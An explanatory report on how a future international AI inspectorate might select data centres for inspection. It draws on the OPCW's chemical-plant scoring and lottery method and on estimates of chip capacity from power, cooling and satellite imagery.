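# Choosing which AI data centres to inspect: risk-based targeting with declared and intelligence indicators

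## Why inspectors must choose among AI data centres

Researchers have proposed inspecting data centres as one of several ways to check whether states keep to an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The data centres discussed here hold accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers run thousands of accelerators for months to produce a large AI model from data, a process called training. They also need accelerators for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used accelerator) that would have the same peak performance.

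The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reason for inspecting hardware rather than data or software. Large-scale AI development needs a great deal of physical equipment, which outsiders can find and measure, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad.

A system of inspections would start from declarations, in which a state or an operator reports a site's location, owner, chips, power and customers. The inspectorate, the body that selects and carries out inspections under the agreement, would then send teams to some of the declared sites to check the declarations. These visits are routine inspections, which require no accusation. A challenge inspection is one that a state requests because it suspects another state of a violation, and it may target an undeclared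 site.

As of December 2026, no international AI inspectorate exists. The closest proposal came in September, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The United States and China plan only a dialogue and a channel for serious incidents, and it is unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When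 their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). With no AI inspectorate to study, evidence on how one might choose its sites has to come from elsewhere, such as chemical and nuclear inspections, US export controls on chips, domestic regulators, and researchers who track data centres from public sources.

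### What inspectors would have to confirm

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared use could happen in a known data centre, on chips whose time the operator has not fully accounted for, or in a data centre that the state has hidden. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that a declared site holds the chips its operator reported, that the operator uses them only as the agreement permits, and that no undeclared site exists elsewhere.

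The *Summary* of a longer study of verification by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says visiting inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. MIRI, which expects powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone, thinks states could begin this almost immediately with current technology.

Verifying how chips are used is much harder than counting them. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, and an inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips which of the two it was doing last week. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort on special monitoring hardware. Until then, an inspector might have to rely on logs, on rerunning a sample of past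 computations, or on patterns in power draw. In the early years, even a selection rule that picks the right data centre will do little good if the violation is in the software and the inspectors can only count chips.

Proposals also differ on whether inspectors should visit sites that have given no cause for concern. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US–China agreement under which each side declares in advance any training run above a set size. A joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and requests access when the evidence suggests a breach. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, the arms-control researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari would send inspectors in response to anomalies and at the request of states, but would add routine visits to the largest facilities.

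### How many sites, how many visits

The length of the list depends on how large a site must be before it has to be declared. In a commonly cited estimate from July 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim put the number of data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (MW) at 335 to 1,325, with 70% confidence. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW. A load of 10 MW corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 0.1 MW to roughly 100.

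*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still relied on these counts three years later, but they need to be used with care. Pilz and Heim said their 10 MW figure was probably too low because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese facilities, and more data centres have been built since. The counts also include data centres of every kind, many of which hold no accelerators worth inspecting. The number of AI sites could therefore be well below the range or, by now, above it. The ratio between the two size classes is more reliable. Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW multiplies the number of sites by roughly ten to a hundred.

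Koopmanschap and Barten collected possible treaty thresholds from existing proposals. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100 chips. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^17 operations per second and Aguirre from 10^18, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s, since one H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. All three thresholds are far below 10 MW. Thresholds this low would make it harder to avoid monitoring by spreading the training of a large model over many small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, and MIRI points out that watching only large data centres gives cheats a motive to try it.

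According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. If each activity were a visit, an AI inspectorate with that capacity could visit every data centre above 10 MW at least twice a year, even if their number were at the top of the 2023 range. It could visit only 10% to 30% of the sites above 0.1 MW in a year.

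The IAEA dates from 1957, however, and a new body would more probably start at the size of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors to inspect chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If, for illustration, 100 AI inspectors worked in teams of four and each team made ten visits a year, their 250 visits would cover between a fifth and three quarters of the sites above 10 MW, and 1% to 2.5% of the sites above 0.1 MW. Difficulty hiring inspectors could reduce the number of visits further. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers.

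Politics may limit the number of inspections before budgets do. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of technical analysis. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. If states bargained over AI inspections in the same way, an inspectorate might get only a handful of visits per country, and its effectiveness would depend almost entirely on which sites it chose.

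### Important sites and suspicious sites

An inspectorate can pick a site because a violation there would matter more, or because one is more likely. People often conflate these reasons as "risk", but they can lead inspectors to choose different sites.

Suppose an inspectorate must choose between two data centres. One has 100,000 H100-equivalents, a well-known owner, clean records and a 0.5% chance of a violation. The other has 2,000 H100-equivalents, inconsistent records and a 10% chance. Multiplying chance by capacity gives an expected 500 H100-equivalents in violation at the large site and 200 at the small one. An inspectorate that wants to limit the computing power in violation would therefore inspect the large site, even though it would find nothing there 199 times out of 200. An inspectorate whose funders judge it by the violations it finds would inspect the small one. Multiplying chance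 by capacity is a simplification, however. If the agreement bans only very large training runs, 2,000 chips may be too few to complete one in a useful time, and the small site would matter only as part of a network.

The distinction between likelihood and consequence also applies to indicators, the observable facts that raise or lower a site's priority. A high accelerator count is mostly evidence of consequence, while a discrepancy between the site's declaration and some other record or measurement is evidence of likelihood. An inspectorate may well combine both in a risk score, a single number that sets a site's rank or its chance of being drawn for inspection. But a site can then score high just because it is large, and its government will have good reason to object if other states treat the score as a sign of suspicion.

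Likelihood also depends on the base rate, the share of all sites that are in violation, which no indicator measures. If 10 of 1,000 declared sites are in violation, the base rate is 1%. Suppose an indicator flags 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 compliant sites, which are false positives. Inspectors who visit all 107 flagged sites and recognise every violation they see will find 8. Their hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation, is about 7.5%. If they chose 107 sites at random instead, they would expect to find about one violation.

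The indicator makes each visit seven times as likely to find a violator, but more than nine in ten visits still end at a compliant site. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that the indicator is bad, and a flag is far from proof of guilt. The indicator also missed two violators, which would never be inspected if inspectors visited only flagged sites. This is the basic argument for a random floor, a minimum chance of inspection that every site keeps regardless of its score.

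The result is very sensitive to the base rate. With one violator among the 1,000 sites instead of ten, the same indicator would yield a hit rate below 1%. Nobody knows the base rate for an AI agreement, since no such agreement exists, and it could easily be lower than in this example if most operators are ordinary companies with much to lose. False positives also do more harm than wasting a trip. Daley stresses that the access which reassures one side can expose the other side's secrets, and a compliant operator bears that exposure even though there is no violation to find.

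### Declared and undeclared sites

Inspectors can rank only the sites on their list. For each declared site, the inspectorate knows the location, holds a report to compare with other evidence, and has a right to enter. It has none of these for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for undeclared sites as a separate problem, and the one most likely to become intractable as smaller sites become dangerous.

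The research group Epoch AI, which catalogues large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, so 15% is a lower bound on what a determined search could find. It traced many more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that owned them. Knowing a chip's owner is useful, but it does not tell inspectors where the chip is.

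The search is harder still because hidden sites are rare among the buildings they resemble. Small data centres look like ordinary buildings from outside (the section after next covers the physical limits of detection), and the candidates include millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers with loads around 0.1 MW. Suppose ten hidden sites lie among one million such buildings, and a detection method flags eight of them while wrongly flagging just 1% of the rest. The inspectorate then has eight real sites among about 10,000 false ones. An indicator this accurate would be excellent for ranking declared sites, but it is nearly useless for finding hidden ones until other evidence, such as a whistleblower's report or a sales record, has narrowed the list.

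Mistakes also do more harm when inspectors are searching for undeclared sites. A poor choice among declared sites only wastes a routine visit that the state had already agreed to accept. In a search, it can mean demanding entry to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, both of which draw steady power much as a data centre does, and in effect accusing the host government of cheating. States have been reluctant to go that far. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator, so they want anomalies in computing data to trigger some inspections automatically.

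Inspecting declared sites and searching for undeclared ones help each other. If inspectors count 8,000 accelerators at a site that declared 10,000, the missing 2,000 are a lead in the search. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if states tracked every new chip from the factory into a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. Without such tracking, an inspectorate has to divide its staff between the two tasks. Ranking the declared sites better does not replace the search, because a state that expects close inspection of those sites can put the forbidden work in a building that it never declares.

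## How chemical weapons inspectors score plants and draw them by lot

Since 2000, the OPCW has had to choose which declared sites to inspect because there are too many to visit them all. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the most worrying chemicals on three lists, called schedules, and sets separate inspection rules for the sites that handle them. It also covers "other chemical production facilities", which are ordinary factories making carbon-based chemicals that aren't on the lists. Most have nothing to do with weapons, but some have equipment that could make them. At the end of 2024, 4,441 of these sites in 80 states were open to inspection (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW inspected 137 of them that year, or about 3%. At that pace, inspecting every site once would take about 32 years. In the same year, it inspected 39% of the facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group.

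More visits are unlikely to solve the problem soon. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 130 visits to these other facilities in 2025 and warns that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several states might keep inspectors from completing the 2026 plan.

The treaty requires the OPCW to choose these sites at random, but also to weight the draw by geography, the information it holds about each site, and proposals from member states. The OPCW has changed its method twice. Gülay (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a set of slides for diplomats, explained that the OPCW at first drew a state, with every state equally likely, and then drew a site within it. The only factory in a small country was therefore as likely to be drawn as all the hundreds of factories in a large one combined. In 2008 the OPCW replaced this with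 a single draw among sites, weighted by how many sites each state had and how relevant they were. The current method, which improved the targeting, took effect in January 2012. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes every step of it.

### The A15 score

The method begins with a score for each site, which the OPCW calls A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
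|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make the chemicals in question | The number of plants (the formula raises it to the power 1.5) |
| M | The site's yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemistry | 7 if at least one plant makes chemicals containing these elements; otherwise 1 |
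| A | Time since the last inspection | Years since the last inspection divided by 10; 1 if there was none in the past ten years |

The score includes the factor P because these elements occur in the classic chemical weapons, such as sarin, which contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas, which contains sulphur. The product groups with a G of 7 include medicines and pesticides, whose makers tend to have equipment and skills closer to those a weapons programme would need. A site making 50,000 tonnes a year gets the same M of 1 as a site making 500, probably because the largest sites make bulk chemicals on equipment built for one product, which would be hard to convert.

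A site that has never been inspected, with four plants that together make 5,000 tonnes of pesticides a year, some of them containing phosphorus, scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. Without the phosphorus chemistry it would score 168. If inspectors had visited two years ago, the 1,176 would fall to 235. A site with a single plant making 500 tonnes of something in the lowest product group scores 1.

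A15 measures how useful a site would be to someone making chemical weapons, which the OPCW calls the site's "relevance". It mostly scores consequence, as defined in the previous section, and includes almost nothing about likelihood. Every input except the date of the last inspection comes from the state's own declaration. Suppose only one of the four plants in the example handles phosphorus. If the state left that plant out of its declaration, both N and P would fall, and the site's score would drop from 1,176 to about 109. Honest errors in declarations also matter, and in 2024 they led inspectors to make three visits to sites that turned out not to be open to inspection.

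In 2011 the OPCW regrouped the products behind G so that the scores would agree better with what inspectors had seen on site. It had no set of violations to tune the score to, so it could only use inspectors' judgments of relevance. In the 200 industry inspections of 2024, the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended fuller information in declarations. This record is reassuring about the chemical industry, but it means that nobody can test whether high-scoring sites are more likely to break the rules. An AI inspectorate with a low base rate of violations would be in the same position, perhaps for decades.

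### Three pools and a reserve for repeat visits

The OPCW first sorts sites into four pools, rather than simply visiting those with the highest scores. It splits each state's uninspected sites into thirds by score. The top thirds from all states form pool A, the middle thirds form pool B and the bottom thirds form pool C. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D.

The OPCW reserves a share of each year's inspections for repeat visits, which it draws from pool D. The share was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had risen to 20% by 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to sites in pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. In 2015, by Gülay's figures, the OPCW had 169 inspections to allocate among 4,278 sites. It reserved 34 for repeat visits, which left 135 first visits, or about 115 from pool A, 13 from pool B and 7 from pool C.

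The OPCW chose these percentages to balance targeting against deterrence. Because the three pools start out roughly equal in size, a site in pool A is about 17 times as likely to be drawn as one in pool C. The operators of low-scoring sites still know they could be inspected.

Because the OPCW divides each state's sites separately, a site's pool depends on how it compares with other sites in the same country. A factory with a score of 8 can be in pool A in one state while a factory with a score of 40 is in pool B in another. The chance of selection also drops steeply at each boundary between pools. A site just above the line between pools A and B is about eight times as likely to be drawn as one just below it, though their scores may be nearly the same. If a state has only one uninspected site, the OPCW's rounding of the thirds always puts it in pool B.

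### Weighting the draw by state and by score

Within each pool the draw is random but weighted. The OPCW works out each state's share in two ways and takes the average.

A state's geographical share is its points divided by the total for all states, and a state with n sites in the pool gets 1 + √n/2 points. A state with 4 sites gets 2 points and a state with 100 sites gets 6. That is 0.5 points per site in the smaller state and 0.06 in the larger, so on this half of the calculation each site in the larger state has about one-eighth the chance of being picked.

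The technical share uses the same formula with scores in place of sites. It is 1 + √S/2, where S is the total A15 score of the state's sites in the pool.

The OPCW then divides each state's chance of selection among its sites. It splits the geographical share equally and the technical share in proportion to score. If a state's two shares are the same size, a site that scores ten times the state's average has 5.5 times the chance of an average site, and a site that scores close to zero still has half the average chance. The equal split therefore acts as a random floor within each pool. It also stops factor A from cutting a site's chance almost to zero in the year after an inspection.

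So the score makes a difference between two sites in the same state, but the square roots can easily outweigh it between sites in different states. Suppose a pool contains only two states, one with 4 sites that score 5 each and the other with 100 sites that score 100 each. The small state gets 25% of the geographical share and 6% of the technical share, which average to 15%, or 3.9% per site. The large state gets the remaining 85%, or 0.85% per site. A site that scores 5 is then more than four times as likely to receive inspectors as one that scores 100.

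Two treaty caps apply after the draw. No site may receive more than two inspections a year, and no state may receive more than three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a limit of 20. The state cap also counts sites that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, the least restricted list. A state with 100 sites can receive 8 inspections a year. The limit of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so a state with 1,000 sites knows that inspectors will visit at most 2% of them in any year. When a state reaches its cap, the OPCW gives the surplus visits to other states in the order they were drawn.

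Before the draw, staff check the declarations and run several simulations to see how the visits would be spread across pools and regions. They correct errors and freeze the data, and then the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. States know the full formula but not which sites it will select.

### How well the method targets

Since 2013 the OPCW has reported to its members every year on how the selection performed. Its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives median scores for the 2022 selection of 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, so the split into thirds does separate the sites by score. The medians a year earlier were 47, 9 and 1, according to the 2022 report. In the 2022 selection, sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of all inspectable sites and received 40% of the planned inspections.

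That is nearly twice what a plain lottery would give them, but less than the 54% of inspections that the OPCW expected to go to sites in this range when it introduced the method. One reason for the shortfall is that each first visit moves a high-scoring site out of pool A and into the pool for repeats, so the sites that remain are less relevant on average.

Within a pool, the OPCW found that the score has little or no effect on which sites come up. The figures for pool A in 2022 are in fact somewhat worse than that:

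| A15 score | Share of the sites in pool A | Share of planned inspections from pool A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

A site with a score below 10 was about one and a half times as likely to be selected as a site with a score of 100 or more. The two-state example above suggests why. The low-scoring sites in pool A are probably in countries with few factories, where the geographical points raise every site's chances regardless of its score. The caps have a similar effect because they take visits away from the countries with the most sites. Nearly all the targeting therefore comes from the fixed 85/10/5 split, and the more elaborate arithmetic after it mainly spreads visits among states.

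The OPCW has been inconsistent about how much this matters. Its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020), which covers the 2019 inspections, concluded that the method only partially met its goals and recommended a better probability calculation within each pool. Its reports in 2022 and 2023 concluded that the method met its goals, although the numbers had improved only slightly and both reports contain the same finding about scores within pools.

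The geographic results are closer to what member states asked for. In 2011 they set a target for at least 50%, and if possible 60%, of the states with inspectable sites to receive an industry inspection each year. The plan for 2022 covered 42 of 79 states, or 53%. Asian states had 59% of the sites and were due to receive 51% of the inspections, while Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and was due to receive 8%.

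All of these figures describe plans. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 55 of the 169 inspections it had budgeted for these facilities, and in 2021 it carried out 38 of 162. It moved sites left over from one year's plan into the next year's.

A slower problem is that most countries are running out of uninspected sites. By 2022, three quarters of the states had none or almost none left, and the OPCW expected another 15 to reach that point within a few years. Four or five states would still have large numbers. The pools were designed for a time when most sites had never been inspected, and the OPCW does not divide pool D into thirds. In most countries, it will soon be choosing only which sites to reinspect. Some states have already complained that inspectors return to the same sites too often, and in 2019 the OPCW changed the method to make quick repeats less likely.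 The change is fairer to operators, but it also lets them infer that a recently inspected site will probably not be inspected again for a while.

### Why the method is still "interim"

The OPCW has called its selection method an interim measure since 2007, and was still doing so in 2023. The method remains provisional because member states have never agreed on how their own proposals, the treaty's third basis for weighting the draw, would work. Until they agree, the OPCW leaves such proposals out. In 2024, states were still holding consultations on how well the selection performs.

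Agreement has probably been difficult because a state that could add weight to particular sites could keep sending inspectors to a rival's factories without making an accusation. A challenge inspection, by contrast, requires the accuser to come forward. But without states' proposals, governments that have satellites, intelligence services and export records lose the natural route for using what they know to influence routine visits. The OPCW has also made narrow use of the "information available" to it, counting only the declaration and the date of the last visit in the A15 score. No state asked for a challenge inspection in 2024, so suspicions did not reach inspectors that way either.

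The "interim" label has done little practical harm. The OPCW has used the current method for more than a decade without a final agreement, and an AI inspectorate could start the same way, with a provisional formula and a yearly report on its results. It should be more careful about the declaration form, because it will probably have to ask at the beginning for any information it wants to use in its score. When states asked for better targeting in 2011, the OPCW had to achieve it without requesting any new information in declarations.

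### Which factors have a counterpart in AI

The lottery carries over easily to AI data centres because the pools, the reserve for repeat inspections and the equal split within a state don't depend on chemistry. Only some of the factors in the score carry over.

For data centres, the obvious counterpart to the number of plants is the number of accelerators or, better, H100-equivalents. The right exponent is less clear. With an exponent of 1.5, a site with ten times the computing capacity would get about 32 times the score. That would make sense if capacity were much more dangerous in one place than spread over several. If developers can split a training run among many sites with little loss, as Harack and colleagues assume, there is less reason for an exponent above 1.

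Time since the last inspection is also useful for scoring data centres, but the ten-year scale is too long. Nvidia began selling the H100 only in 2022, and an operator could replace every chip in a building long before the building's score had recovered. It would make more sense to restore the full score whenever the operator declares new chips or a larger power supply.

The data centre equivalent of production range is size. Mid-sized chemical sites get the highest value, but for data centres the value would rise with size, because a violation generally matters more at a larger site. Product group corresponds roughly to declared use, such as training, inference or renting out capacity to customers. However, a data centre can switch from serving users to training a model without rewiring, while a chemical maker needs time and money to change its products.

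Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine chemistry has no good equivalent in AI data centres, and this is the most serious gap. P is useful because it picks out a minority of sites by a physical property closely tied to the weapons. A list of a site's AI chips does not separate permitted from forbidden work in the same way, because the same chips can do both. Fast network links among thousands of accelerators might come closest, since large training runs have usually depended on them. But big inference sites have such links too, and a factor that is high for nearly every large site would add little information beyond the accelerator count.

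If AI sites were concentrated in a few countries, an inspectorate that copied the geographical formula would send disproportionately few inspections to those countries. Suppose that one state has 400 data centres in a pool and 40 other states have four each. The first state has 71% of the sites but gets 11 of 91 geographical points, or 12%. If every site had a score of 50, that state would receive about 15% of the visits from the pool, and the treaty's cap would limit it to 20 a year whatever its share. Spreading visits widely helps to answer accusations of bias, but an inspectorate worried about the largest training runs would be sending most of its teams to countries where those runs are least likely to take place.

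A15 leaves out many of the signals that researchers hope to use in choosing AI data centres to inspect. The OPCW finds discrepancies in most of the larger chemical transfers that states declare, but does not use them to choose these sites. The score also has no factor for who owns a site, who its customers are, how much power it draws or what an intelligence service suspects.

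## Accelerator counts, power and cooling

The declared number of accelerators is the natural starting point for an AI inspectorate's score, as the number of plants was for the OPCW. The accelerator count measures how much a violation would matter but not how likely one is.

Inspectors would first have to convert the count to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, then divides by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for one H100. Most developers of leading models now train with 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. The treaty thresholds quoted earlier assume a slower, more precise format, for which the H100 figure is about half as large, at 10^15. An agreement that set limits in operations per second would have to name the format, or operators could halve their reported capacity by using the figure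 for the slower one.

Ranking sites by power instead would change the order. These are the four largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's database (IT power is the electricity for the computing equipment alone):

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
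| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-largest computing capacity, probably because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which perform fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's recent ones.

Like most inputs to the OPCW's score, the accelerator count comes from a declaration, so inspectors need a way to test it from outside. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. A large site therefore needs power lines, a substation and rows of cooling units, which are all hard to hide.

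### From chips to megawatts

Epoch's first formula gives the power that a known number of chips needs at full load:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and network cards in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, accounts for the computing equipment outside the AI servers.

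Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for its standard server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kW per chip. At that rate, a site that declares 50,000 H100s would need 63.75 MW for the chips and their servers. Multiplying by 1.14 gives an IT power of about 73 MW.

The whole building needs more, because cooling, lighting and power conversion also use electricity:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch uses the ratio at peak capacity, which is higher than the yearly average because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. It assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. The example site needs about 102 MW at 1.4 but would need 87 MW at 1.2, so an inspector who knows only the facility power also needs the right ratio.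 Applying 1.2 to a 102 MW site with a true ratio of 1.4 would give an estimate of 58,000 chips instead of the actual 50,000.

Often nobody outside the company knows either the chip count or the power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, on why the group looks at cooling in these cases: it is a useful clue to power, and power is in turn a clue to computing capacity and cost. The formula is:

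IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Analysts count the cooling units in satellite images. They estimate each unit's capacity from its type, floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships that Epoch found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead, which corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, lies between 1 and the peak PUE, so the example site should have between 73 and 102 MW of cooling.

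Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one building in Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Three such towers would be enough to cool the 50,000 H100s.

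### How many chips the error could cover

Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. (This factor is unrelated to the peak PUE of 1.4.) An inspector who estimated the example site at 73 MW could not rule out a true figure of 102 MW, enough for 70,000 H100s, or 52 MW, enough for about 36,000. The operator could therefore have 20,000 undeclared chips in the building without the site looking unusual. That is twenty times the 1,000 H100s at which Aguirre's proposal would require a licence.

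The margin grows with the size of the site. At Colossus 2, 40% of capacity would be about 445,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than four times the capacity of a leading data centre in mid-2024, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts at 100,000. Epoch's estimates for its best-documented sites are probably off by less than a factor of 1.4, but power is still a weak check on the absolute number of chips at the sites where a violation would matter most.

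Much of the uncertainty comes from the cooling model. According to manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the real cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a chip count, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch tuned it on the same reference data. Errors could be larger at new sites, especially those with unfamiliar equipment.

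Mistaking one type of cooling for another can distort a power estimate more than miscounting fans. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total facility power, some from reports and others from its chip and cooling models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. An inspectorate would also have the declared chip type, which Epoch usually has to infer from the owner's purchases and the building's opening date.

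If the operator lied about the type of chip, however, power would be little help in detecting the lie. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, the example site's 73 MW would support about 85,000 H100-equivalents instead of 50,000. An operator who replaced H100s with newer chips could raise the site's computing capacity by 70% without changing its electricity use or cooling. Only a visit or a record of the chips' delivery would reveal the swap.

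### When power and chips don't match

An inspectorate could divide the site's estimated IT power by the IT power its declared chips would need. A ratio near 1 would support the declaration. A ratio well above or below 1 would raise the site's priority, although high and low ratios could indicate different violations.

A ratio well above 1 suggests undeclared chips. There are several innocent explanations:

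- Companies open data centres in stages over months or years, and may install the power and cooling for a hall before its chips arrive.
- Operators buy spare cooling units in case some fail, and size the system for the hottest days.
- The building may also hold ordinary servers, which a declaration of AI chips would leave out.
- The inspectorate may have assumed too little power per chip, or misidentified the cooling equipment.

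A ratio well below 1 suggests missing or idle chips. Missing chips are the greater concern, because they may be running at an undeclared site. But the ratio may also be low because a delivery is late, the servers draw less than the maker's stated maximum, or the cooling is out of sight. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch expects designs like this to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

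The most common innocent cause of a low meter reading is that chips don't always run at full load. Epoch puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A meter at the example site would therefore average between 61 and 81 MW over a normal month, well short of 102 MW. Since 40,000 H100s at full load would also need about 81 MW, inspectors could not use the average to tell a compliant site at the top of the normal range from one with 10,000 chips missing and the rest at full load. Comparing the month's highest reading with the declaration would be a better test, because even an operator with a lot of idle time will probably run most of its chips at once occasionally.

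A simple rule would flag any site whose ratio was above 1.4. If Epoch's errors are as likely to be high as low, the rule would wrongly flag about 10% of compliant sites, the same rate as the indicator in the first section, which found 8 of 10 violators. The power rule would find fewer unless the violators were careless, because it reliably catches only operators whose undeclared chips add well over 40% to the declared number. It would be better at detecting an undeclared hall than a few extra racks.

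### Images, permits, meters and thermal surveys

Satellite images and permits show how much power a site could use, while utility meters and thermal images show whether it is using any. An inspectorate that relied on only one kind of source would mistake an empty building for a busy one, or miss equipment that had not yet been switched on.

Of these sources, only satellite images need no permission from the host state. Analysts can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A big flat-roofed building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need images at 30 cm per pixel or better. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation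 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of only 10 metres, which is enough to follow land clearing and construction.

Images also have their best record of catching inaccurate claims during construction. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", and nobody had agreed to an inspection regime. Still, the same comparison would work for checking a declaration that a site was not yet ready for chips. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show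 the layout of the halls, which analysts could use to estimate how many rows of racks will fit.

Aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 temporary gas turbines in spring 2025, although local authorities had offered xAI permits for only 15. Residents complained and xAI began removing the extra turbines. Satellite images showed 12 turbines by October, when xAI had permission for 15 permanent ones. The Memphis utility had also published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation at the site. Analysts could infer that a third substation of similar size would supply about as much, and the utility later confirmed plans for another 150 MW.

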